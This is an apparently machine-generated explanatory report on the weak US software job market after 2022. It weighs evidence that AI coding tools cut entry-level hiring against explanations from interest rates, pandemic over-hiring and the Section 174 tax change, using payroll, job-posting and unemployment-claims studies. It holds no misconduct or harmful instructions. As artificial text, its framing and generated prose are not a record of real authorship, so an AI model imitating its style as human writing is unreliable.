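# How AI affects hiring, pay and job security for software engineers in a weak job market

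## The software job market since 2022 and the terms needed to read it

Software engineers, or software developers, design, write and maintain computer programs. American employers advertised a very large number of jobs for them in 2021 and early 2022. Openings then fell sharply, and by early 2025 the job site Indeed listed about a third fewer developer jobs than just before the pandemic. A partial recovery was under way by mid-2026. Over the same years, AI tools that write code spread through the profession. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which handles much of the coding from plain-language instructions, in February 2025. People disagree about how much these tools contributed to the slump, partly because they quote different statistics as though they all measured the same thing.

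### Openings, hires and the wider American job market

Labour demand is the number of workers of a given kind that firms want to employ at a given wage. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from vacancies, hiring and pay. The market is tight when there are many vacancies relative to job seekers, so that employers compete for staff, and slack when there are few, so that job seekers compete for jobs.

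One simple measure of labor market tightness is the number of job openings per unemployed person. American employers had 7.7 million openings in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October*, 2026), and 6.9 million people were unemployed in November (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026). That is about 1.1 openings per unemployed person, which does not look like a slack market.

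But an opening shows only that a firm intends to hire. Hires are the people who start a job in a given month, and separations are the people who leave one, whether they resign or the firm lays them off. There were 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations in October 2026. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.1 million separations in *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025). Of these, 2.9 million were resignations and 1.9 million were layoffs and discharges, so most people who left a job chose to. Openings and hires can move in opposite directions. In October 2026, openings reached their highest level since May 2024 while hires fell by 104,000, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026).

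The November figures have the same odd mixture. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls shrank by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the September and October totals. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because the labour force lost about 178,000 people that month and the official count of the unemployed leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, while inflation was 3.7%. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and firms have few idle people left to hire.

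Weinberg may be right about people who already have jobs. But for people trying to enter the field, a month with almost no net hiring is bad news whatever the unemployment rate. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), the Associated Press estimated that the unemployment rate was about 7.1% among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering.

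### Stocks and flows

The easiest mistake to make about this market is probably confusing stocks with flows. The number of people employed on a given date is a stock, and the number hired over a month or a year is a flow.

A firm with 100 developers might lose and replace ten each year. If it stops hiring, its new hires fall by 100%, but after a year it still employs 90 developers. If fewer developers leave because other firms aren't hiring either, it may still employ 97 or 98, so newcomers can't get a job there even though its headcount has barely changed.

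Something like this happened in American technology work. By July 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), job postings in technology and mathematics stood 36% below their level of February 2020. Yet the number of people working in those occupations in 2024 was still 19% above 2019, after slipping 2% during the year, while employment in the whole economy had grown 2.4%. Both figures are correct, and a person could build a cheerful or a gloomy story on either one alone. (Postings are an awkward case, since a count of advertisements open on a given day is strictly a stock. They are useful because they give an early sign of the hiring that firms intend to do.)

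### Job postings from the peak to 2026

Many of the job-posting figures in circulation come from Hiring Lab, the research arm of Indeed. Its seasonally adjusted index sets the number of postings on 1 February 2020 at 100. Postings across all technology occupations peaked in early 2022 at more than double that baseline. By 22 July 2022, software development postings were already falling but were still 96.4% above the baseline, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2022). They fell by nearly 30% between December 2021 and October 2022, the steepest drop of any occupation, according to Indeed data reported by Fortune (2022).

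The decline continued, more slowly after 2023, and varied by job title. By early 2025, postings with the title "software engineer" were down 49% from early 2020, and those for several specialists, including Android, iOS, Java and web developers, were down more than 60%. Postings for machine learning engineers, who build AI systems, were up 59%.

Indeed's index of software job postings, republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stood at about 66 in early February 2025. It had barely changed a year later. On 23 January 2026 it was 31.8% below the baseline and up 0.8% on the year, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026). Related fields did worse, with postings in data analysis and in IT support and systems falling by 10% to 14% over the same twelve months. The software index then rose to 72 by 1 May 2026.

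American software job postings rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and June 2026, while postings of all kinds fell by 7%. Guillermo Gallacher, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, published these figures on 8 July 2026 in *AI and Job Postings: From Destruction to Creation?*. Even after the rise, Indeed Hiring Lab noted, software postings remained about 27.5% below their level before the pandemic. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?*, published by Tech Times UK in October 2026, repeated the 15% figure from a CNBC report, but the data behind it end in June.

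Part of the 15% rise seems to come from counting from a low point. A 15% rise to an index of 72.5 implies a level of about 63 in late February 2025, but the index had been at 66 two or three weeks earlier. Counted from early February, the recovery is closer to 10%. This is only a rough check because Indeed revises its series.

### The seniority of the new openings

In Gallacher's analysis, senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and the two groups overlap. Many people have taken the 71% as proof that beginners did not benefit from the recovery.

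The growth in senior postings is weaker evidence of a shift toward senior hiring than it appears, because most software postings were already for senior roles. In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3% were for senior roles and only 4.5% for entry-level ones, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If both analyses defined senior roles the same way, these roles made up about the same share of the growth as of all postings, and the recovery left the mix roughly unchanged.

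The mix of seniority levels had shifted before that. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology postings rose by 9 percentage points. Almost all of this came from mid-level roles, whose share fell by 7.7 points, while the entry-level share fell by just over one point. The entry-level share was already very small, so even a small drop can still hurt junior applicants, and employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply. But the 71% figure alone does not show that mid-level roles lost the most share.

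The definition of "senior" also varies by source. The 2026 classification sorts each advertisement by the tasks and training it describes. Entry-level roles typically need up to one year of experience, mid-level roles two to four, and senior roles five or more, or else advanced specialist knowledge. Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) used job titles and stated years of experience, and covered all technology work. It found that 42% of postings in the second quarter of 2025 required at least five years, up from 37% three years before. The 42% can't be compared with the 69.3% to measure a change in seniority, because the occupations and the method both differ.

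### Why another count shows a stall

A month after the 15% figure made the news, the newsletter writer Lenny Rachitsky (2026) reported in *State of the tech job market* that demand for engineers had stalled. Open engineering roles had grown by 29% through 2024 and 15% through 2025, but by only 2.5% in the latest year, and there were fewer in November 2026 than in March.

These numbers come from TrueUp, a company that tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies around the world. Indeed's series covers only the United States but includes any employer that advertises on Indeed, including banks, hospitals and manufacturers. Gallacher's data also stop in June, while TrueUp's run into the autumn. The two sources therefore don't necessarily contradict each other. Software postings in general could have risen up to June while openings at technology companies were already levelling off,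 or the whole market could have weakened over the summer.

The gap between the two series also ran the other way before 2026. In 2024, TrueUp's count grew quickly while Indeed's technology postings fell slightly. Technology companies may have recovered first, with other employers following. This is consistent with reports from American colleges, which told the Associated Press that their computing graduates are now increasingly hired by small businesses that want help with AI, and less often by the technology giants. But the evidence is thin, and settling the question would require comparing the same kinds of employer over the same months.

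Hiring looks worse than either count of openings. Live Data Technologies, which tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals, found that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026. They hired 239,000 in 2022, and the number has fallen every year since. Rachitsky compares a 44% rise in engineering openings since January 2024 with a 17% fall in hiring, and infers that good engineers are getting harder to hire. That may be true, but the openings are worldwide and the hires are American, so the gap could also come from growth in openings abroad. Firms may also be leaving advertisements up for jobs they are in no hurry to fill. The hiring data end in April 2026, too early to confirm or refute a stall in the autumn.

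### Who the developers are

*AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Board economists Leland Crane and Paul Soto, defines "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill. In the government's monthly household survey, coders made up about 3.7% of American workers in 2022. More than half of them worked in industries where fewer than one worker in ten is a coder. Close to a third worked in computer systems design and related services, an industry made up largely of contractors that build and run software for other organisations. Banks employed about 3.5% of coders, and software publishers about 1%.

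News about layoffs at famous companies covers a small and unusual part of the occupation. A contractor's demand for developers depends on its clients' budgets, which may have little to do with how well Silicon Valley companies are doing.

Official statistics also count "computer programmers" and "software developers" separately. In 2022 there were nearly five developers for every programmer. The official figures for 2024 that Indeed Hiring Lab reviewed showed weakness among programmers and web developers, while software developers were fairly stable. An accurate headline about vanishing programming jobs may therefore concern only programmers, the smaller group.

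The Labor Department's task list suggests that developers design systems and meet clients more than they code. Crane and Soto looked at how workers describe their own duties, concluded that developers code a great deal, and counted them as coders. Under this wider definition, employment of coders has kept growing since 2022, though more slowly than before.

### AI exposure scores

Much of the research on AI and jobs begins by ranking occupations by AI exposure. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) could do, or how much of it people already use one for. Eloundou and colleagues built a widely used score of the first type by asking GPT-4 to judge each occupation's work activities and checking its answers against human ratings. Handa and colleagues built one of the second type from records of what people ask Claude,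 Anthropic's chatbot, to help with. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of those requests but make up 3.4% of the American workforce.

Crane and Soto took roughly the most exposed fifth of employment on each score and found that only about half of the jobs in one group were also in the other. The choice of score hardly matters for coders, since more than 98% of them fall in the top group on either one. But it matters a good deal for any study that compares exposed workers with everyone else, because the two scores would classify many people in other jobs differently.

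A high AI exposure score also doesn't mean that an occupation will shrink. Indeed Hiring Lab found that job postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI between May 2022 and May 2026, but that postings in those occupations generally rebounded most in the last of those four years. Gallacher warns that neither correlation shows what caused the change.

### Four explanations

There are three competing explanations for the slump. The first is that AI tools now do the routine coding that firms used to give to beginners, so firms hire fewer beginners. The second is that firms hired too many developers when borrowing was cheap and cut back once interest rates rose. The third is that technology companies are holding down payrolls to pay for the data centres and chips that AI requires. A more hopeful view is that firms will eventually need more developers, because AI makes software cheaper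 to produce and customers will therefore buy much more of it.

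## The view that AI is replacing entry-level programming work

The argument that AI is replacing entry-level programmers starts from the work firms give beginners. A new developer usually gets small, well-defined jobs, such as fixing a bug, writing a test or adding a field to a form. A senior colleague can check the result quickly, often just by running the code. Language models do such work well. If a model can fix a bug cheaply, the firm has less reason to hire a beginner to do it.

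### Codified and tacit knowledge

Economists who make this argument distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can learn from courses, textbooks or manuals, such as the rules of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and experience. A developer who knows which part of an old payment system breaks whenever anyone changes it has tacit knowledge, and probably couldn't write most of it down.

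Language models learn mainly from text, so they are best at reproducing codified knowledge, which is also most of what a new graduate has to offer. On this account, models substitute for graduates and complement experienced engineers, whose judgement becomes more valuable when there is more machine-written code to check. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) adds that senior developers spend much of their time on design, review, meetings and helping colleagues, which are harder to automate than writing code.

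The line between the two kinds of work may shift. AI systems could solve 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Westby and colleagues limit their argument to the first years after ChatGPT's release and don't expect senior developers to be immune to later systems.

There is also some reason to doubt the premise that AI overlaps most with junior work. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks described in 9.4 million American job postings from every sector and found that senior jobs were, on average, more exposed to AI than junior ones. This may only mean that senior jobs are more often desk jobs, and it doesn't show whether junior or senior developers are more exposed.

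### Why helping beginners can reduce demand for them

Trials of AI assistants, including the coding tool GitHub Copilot, have often found large gains for less experienced workers. Firms may now need fewer people to do the same work, even though each beginner's higher output for the same salary is a reason to hire more of them.

Suppose a firm has 100 routine coding tasks a week and employs ten junior developers who each finish ten. If a tool lets each of them finish 12.5, eight can do all the work and the firm needs two fewer. It would need all ten only if it wanted at least 25% more routine work done. Westby and colleagues accept that cheaper software could raise demand by that much in the long run, but they expect substitution to dominate at first.

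The example is favorable to junior developers because it assumes they keep the routine work. A senior developer who can describe a task to a model as quickly as to a colleague may never give it to a junior.

A firm can shrink its junior staff without layoffs by not replacing those who leave or are promoted. Rewriting a job advertisement is also cheaper and less disruptive than reorganising a team. If the theory is right, the effects should therefore appear first in hiring.

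### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists released the study in August 2025 and revised it substantially in August 2026. They use records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. The study's main panel follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

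The economists give each worker the AI exposure score of their occupation, based mainly on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They then sort occupations into five groups by exposure. The most exposed group includes software developers, customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists. The least exposed group includes cleaners, plumbers and warehouse labourers. A developer who uses AI all day gets the same score as one who never uses it, so the economists can't compare people or firms that use AI with those that don't.

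The headline result is that employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in the other three groups. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations actually fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The gap would be the same if employment in the more exposed occupations had not fallen and employment in the others had grown by 23%.

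Nearly half the gap therefore comes from growth in other jobs. If exposed occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI, then 19% is the right figure. But some young people who failed to find exposed jobs presumably took less exposed ones instead, and each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in less exposed ones. Total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the panel fell by only 1.9%.

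Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35 to 49-year-olds in the two groups most exposed to AI grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole panel. The study finds that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Base pay has also barely diverged between more and less exposed workers.

### Young software developers

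The 19% figure covers many occupations, including software development. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month, tracks developers separately. In its July 2026 release, employment had fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. Batycka (2026), in *AI News*, puts the fall for the youngest group at nearly 20% since late 2022, citing Stanford's annual AI Index report.

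That 20% is easy to confuse with the 19%, but it is a fall in the number of jobs. The matching figure for all exposed occupations is 11%, so young developers have done considerably worse than young people in exposed work generally. (Age is also an imperfect stand-in for experience. A 35-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer counts as an experienced worker in these data.)

The wider pattern doesn't depend on developers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop all computer occupations, the shortfall of the most exposed group relative to the least exposed barely changes, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points, so a slump confined to technology jobs can't explain it. But the result doesn't rule out a technology slump that hit young developers on top of whatever AI did to everyone in exposed work. Such a slump may even explain why young developers did worse than the rest.

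### Why the headline rose from 13% to 19%

The headline figure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) was 13% in the August 2025 version and 16% in the November version. It is now 19%, but the latest figure does not measure the same thing as the first two, so the three figures do not establish a steady deterioration.

The 13% and 16% figures came from a regression that compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, so they exclude cuts that a firm made equally to all its young staff, for example because sales were poor. The 19% figure simply compares 89 with 110, without that adjustment. By the same simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in eleven months. That is still a substantial change, and it came well after the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

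The within-firm result has meanwhile weakened. For the 2026 revision, the economists improved how they match jobs to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes from workers' own job histories. When they apply the August 2025 sample rules to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed group falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed group remains significant. Under looser rules that include smaller firms, both estimates are significant, at roughly 7% and 11%.

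The estimate that weakened is for the most exposed group, which includes developers. If AI is the cause, it is also odd that this group shows a smaller effect than the next most exposed group, which includes lawyers, graphic designers and many kinds of manager. The simple gap requires few modelling choices, but the within-firm comparison better guarded against mistaking a firm's struggles for an effect of AI. Readers who remember the study for that comparison now have less reason to trust it.

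### Reduced hiring

To see whether weaker hiring or more departures caused the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the workers who joined and left firms over twelve months and divide each number by the starting headcount. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group and at every level of exposure. Young workers' departure rate fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, by no less than it did in the least exposed ones, whereas mass layoffs would have raised it. But a gap in hiring rates between these two groups of young workers opened after 2022.

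This fits the theory, and it matches a result from Denmark. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) traced slower employment growth at firms that adopted AI to less hiring rather than layoffs. But a general hiring freeze could also produce a gap among 22 to 25-year-olds, even if AI did nothing. When all firms hire less, people who don't yet have a job suffer most. Occupations exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their entrants arrive at 22 or later and depend on firms hiring then.

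The economists reasonably reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and another among 18 to 21-year-olds, where the timing of entry differs less between more and less exposed jobs. They also calculate that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers so much that they didn't replace all those who left, but still hired enough other workers to replace leavers. The freeze probably made things worse for beginners, but it doesn't look like the whole explanation.

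### Work that AI does and work that it helps with

If AI is causing the decline, employment should fall more where people hand tasks over to AI than where they use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude as automation or complementary use. Automation includes telling Claude to format a document, or pasting in an error message and asking for a fix. Complementary use includes asking how something works or whether a piece of code is correct.

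They then compare occupations by the amount of each type of use. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on automation (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). The effect shrinks to about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and to less than 2 points at older ages. Complementary use has no clear relationship with employment among young workers. Among workers over 40, it is associated with slightly faster employment growth, by about 1.5 to 2.4 points.

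This age pattern is probably the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the decline. There is no obvious reason why interest rates would hurt only young workers, and only in jobs where people delegate to a chatbot. But the study's measure of how people use AI is rough. It counts a debugging session as automation even if a developer makes every decision. Workers in the occupations that score lowest on complementary use also hardly use Claude at all, so the comparison is partly between users and non-users.

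The study's direct test of codified and tacit knowledge is weaker. The economists had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the descriptions of more than 7,500 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. But the instructions to the model listed programming as a codified skill, so the scores can't be used to test whether developers' work is codified. The result for young workers is also no longer statistically significant once the economists account for how many people in each occupation have degrees, though the result for older workers still is.

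### Job advertisements for junior developers

Payroll records show who has a job but not what employers are looking for. Westby and colleagues study employer demand using American job postings collected by the data company Lightcast. They classify a posting as junior if it asks for three years of experience or less, and senior if it asks for four or more. Their main comparison runs from a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to a year after.

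Junior postings fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. Like the payroll gap, this figure compares the two groups, so if senior postings had fallen from 100 to 50, a relative decline of 14% would mean that junior postings fell from 100 to 43. Both kinds fell steeply. Total postings in the main sample dropped by more than half between October 2022 and October 2023, although the sample exaggerates the drop because it leaves out job titles with fewer than five postings in a city that month. Senior postings shared most of the decline in junior postings that year, and the argument about beginners applies only to the additional decline in junior postings.

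Westby and colleagues ran the same comparison on other occupations to see whether the shift away from juniors extended beyond software. The shift was 11% to 13% larger in software than in other computing and mathematical jobs. There was no clear break in mechanical engineering, which requires similar education and pays similar salaries but involves more hands-on work. This is good evidence against explanations that would affect all young engineers, such as weaker schooling during the pandemic. It can't rule out causes specific to software, such as the aftermath of the software hiring boom.

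The timing is another problem for this view. The shift begins almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, when models could solve very few realistic programming problems. The payroll declines, by contrast, became statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which notes that causes other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. Vacancies change before employment does, and some firms may have acted on what they expected AI to do. But a response within weeks, across thousands of employers, is hard to attribute to AI alone.

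Between October 2022 and October 2023, the junior share of software postings fell from 20.2% to 14.5%. The senior share rose by only about one point, while the share that stated no experience requirement rose by more than four, so employers may still have been advertising many of the missing junior jobs without stating a requirement. Westby and colleagues exclude these postings from their main analysis. They report similar results when they include them and predict the missing requirement from the rest of the posting, which is reassuring but depends on how accurate the predictions are.

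### Higher requirements for the same job title

Average required experience in software postings rose by about four months, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Firms may have advertised more jobs with senior titles, such as "principal software engineer", or asked for more experience under the same titles.

Westby and colleagues separate the two by recalculating the average twice. Keeping the mix of job titles as it was in 2022 and changing only the experience each title requires adds about 0.35 years. Keeping each title's requirement as it was and changing only the mix adds about 0.01 years. Almost the entire rise therefore came from firms asking for more experience for the same job titles. A graduate looking for "software engineer" positions would still have found them, but more of them would have required experience the graduate didn't have.

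They interpret this as firms redefining entry-level work around what AI can't do. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, across the economy, employers of junior workers both moved hiring away from jobs exposed to AI and rewrote the tasks in the jobs they kept. But earlier research by Modestino, one of the three authors, found that firms also raise requirements when applicants are plentiful, and the software job market was weakening quickly in 2023. A firm that receives hundreds of applications from experienced developers has good reason to ask for more experience whether or not it uses AI, and the decomposition can't separate the two motives.

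The skills in the remaining junior postings shifted toward problem solving, communication and attention to detail. Knowing how to build AI systems did not protect beginners. Junior postings that asked for AI-building skills fell 46%, from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, while senior ones fell only from 4,338 to 3,934. The paper gives the junior drop as 86.1%, apparently because it divides by the later number. The evidence on communication is weaker because it comes from extending a one-year trend in a straight line, which predicted that by late 2023 no posting asking for interpersonal communication would be junior.

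### Trends from before ChatGPT

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a short companion to the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that no single study, including their own, can settle how AI affects jobs. They themselves raise several problems with the payroll evidence.

Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI was already diverging before ChatGPT existed. Office jobs survived the pandemic better than most, so young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Some of this fall must be a reversal of the earlier gain.

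They reply that the boom had already worn off by November 2022, when the relative position of exposed occupations was back to its 2018 and 2019 level. The remaining fall of about 17 points came afterwards and took these occupations well below that level, where a simple return to normal would not have taken them. This answers the pandemic boom explanation fairly well, but a slower decline in entry-level office work, driven by other causes, could also have continued past the old level.

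### Education

The result also weakens when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The shortfall for the most exposed young workers falls from 18 to 9 percentage points and is only marginally significant. In the panel that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that controlling for education may remove part of the effect they want to measure, because degrees teach codified knowledge, which may be what AI replaces. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also find that in occupations where few workers have degrees, youth employment fell in jobs more exposed to AI and grew in less exposed ones. Worsening education among graduates can't explain that difference.

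Most developers have degrees. In occupations where at least 70% of workers do, employment of young people declined overall, and the difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI was small. The lower end of the range is therefore probably the safer guide for developers.

### National surveys

The payroll panel overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, so the economists checked it against the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, not distinguishable from zero. They suspect that part of the difference comes from changes in how the Bureau weights respondents to account for immigration. Without weighting, the survey's gap rises only to 4.7 points.

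Most of the difference between the payroll data and the survey comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where many developers work, the gap is 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The survey's estimate for these industries is imprecise, and could be anywhere from 7 to 35 points. Even so, the evidence for a gap is stronger for the industries that matter most for software than for the country as a whole.

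Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey, and including people who want a job but have stopped looking didn't change the result. But the study covers graduates of every subject, and a computer science graduate in an unrelated job counts as employed. Unemployment could therefore stay flat while entry-level programming jobs disappear.

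## The view that interest rates and over-hiring caused the slump

American software job postings were already falling by July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have caused the early decline. Sceptics of the AI explanation think the causes of that decline may also account for most of the later slump. They mainly blame the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for raising interest rates from March 2022, and firms for hiring developers unusually fast during the pandemic. A 2022 change in American tax law may have made the slump worse.

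### How higher interest rates reach software teams

Software usually costs money long before it earns any. A firm may pay developers for two years to build a product, then collect any profit over the following ten. To decide whether the product is worth building, the firm compares that profit with what the same money would earn elsewhere. A profit of X dollars that arrives in t years is worth X/(1 + r)^t dollars today, where r is the yearly return available elsewhere. If r is 2%, $100 due in ten years is worth $82 today, but if r is 7%, it is worth $51. The same rise in r lowers the value today of $100 due next year only from $98 to $93. Higher rates therefore have little effect on a product that already has paying customers, but they can make it unprofitable to build one that won't have any for years.

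The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Venture capital funds buy shares in start-ups and wait years for a few of them to succeed, which is less attractive to investors when government bonds pay 5% than when they pay almost nothing. The funds then raise less money and invest less in start-ups, which spend much of their funding on staff. Large technology companies had plenty of cash and little need to borrow, but investors also placed less value on their distant profits and wanted current ones. The easiest spending to cut was on new projects, which are the main reason a firm needs additional developers.

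### The hiring boom and its correction

Interest rates rose just as a hiring boom was ending. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) follows 5,414 mostly large firms based in the Americas and Europe, which together employ 38% of American programmers. During 2021, their monthly hires of technical staff rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of their existing technical staff.

Hiring can collapse after a boom like this even if firms lay nobody off. Suppose a firm has 1,000 developers and loses 200 a year. To grow by 150 in a year, it has to hire 350. To stay at 1,000, it has to hire only 200. To shrink by 100, it hires 100, which is 71% fewer than it would hire to grow.

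The firms in Raymond and Dillon's panel that later bought GitHub Copilot fit this account well. Their hiring rose much more steeply in 2021 than hiring at firms that never bought it, and fell more steeply in 2022, before GitHub began selling the tool to companies.

But a correction should end. Once the firm in the example has shed its extra 100 developers, it has to replace leavers again, and its hiring should recover to about 200, though not to 350. Instead, American firms hired fewer software engineers every year from 2022 to early 2026. That decline has lasted about four years, twice as long as the boom, so over-hiring explains the falls in 2022 and 2023 much better than the one in 2026.

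### The tax treatment of developers' salaries

Until the end of 2021, American companies could deduct the whole cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 changed Section 174 of the tax code so that, from 2022, companies had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad. In the first year, they could claim only half the usual yearly share.

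A start-up that spent all of its $1 million revenue on American developers had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed 21% tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, despite only breaking even. For a firm of constant size, the extra tax shrank as deductions from earlier years accumulated, and disappeared by the sixth year. A firm that kept adding developers continued to owe extra tax, so the rule worked rather like a tax on growth. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work, starting with the 2025 tax year, but kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign work.

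Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that the tax rule explains their payroll results, because the gap they found also appears outside technology jobs. But this doesn't show how much the rule hurt developers, whose salaries it covered.

The reversal of the tax offers a rough test of its role in the slump. Indeed's index of software postings barely rose in the year to January 2026, although the reversal came about halfway through that year. The index picked up over the next few months, so the reversal may have had a delayed effect. But if the tax had been a main cause of the slump, hires should probably have recovered too, and they hadn't by April.

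### The turn in March 2022

The hiring rate in Raymond and Dillon's panel began to fall in March 2022, the month of the first interest rate rise. That was eight months before ChatGPT was released and ten months before GitHub launched the company version of Copilot, in January 2023. The monthly hiring rate also fell by a third at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the overall fall in technical hiring to economy-wide causes.

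Job advertisements began to fall at almost the same time. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analyses 238 million American postings collected by Lightcast from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Both economists work for Google, which has an obvious interest in whether AI is blamed for the slump, but they use the same exposure scores as Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and other researchers have found the same early decline.

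They also doubt that firms could have reorganised around AI so quickly. Almost half of the employment decline that the 2025 payroll study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's underlying model to other companies' software only that March, and it didn't release a business version with privacy guarantees until August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of American businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. (The survey covers every industry, so it probably understates use by software teams.)

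Unemployment records have a similar pattern. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was claiming benefits. That chance began rising in early 2022 for the groups most exposed to AI and levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

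In their statistical model, exposure to AI appears to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When they let the effect of interest rates differ between more and less exposed occupations, this effect becomes statistically insignificant. This is useful evidence, but the data cover only one big cycle of rate rises, and ChatGPT arrived in the middle of it. A few states also depart from the national pattern. In California and Washington, where many of the largest technology companies are based, unemployment risk in computing occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. Claims data also miss most new graduates, who often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

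*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reaches a related conclusion. It compares Lightcast postings from 2018 to 2025 for occupations more and less exposed to AI. The gap between the two groups opened before ChatGPT, did not widen faster afterwards, and stabilised after 2023. But the post dates the start of the gap to before 2022, which is also before the first rate rise. Something else must have started it, and the end of the pandemic boom in office work is an obvious candidate.

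This evidence makes it very unlikely that AI started the slump, but it is much weaker evidence against a later effect. AI systems were poor at programming in 2022 and good at it by 2025, so AI could have begun to weaken an already weak market in 2024, and a test that looks for a break at ChatGPT's release could miss that.

### Why a general slump hits beginners hardest

Employment fell sharply among young developers while older ones gained jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a general hiring freeze would produce much the same pattern, which would make it weaker evidence of AI's effect than it appears.

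They imagine an occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, firms hire nobody and lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300. Each older group also loses its oldest members, but it gains the same number from the group below, so its size doesn't change. Employment falls by 25% among the youngest workers and not at all among the rest, although firms treated every age alike.

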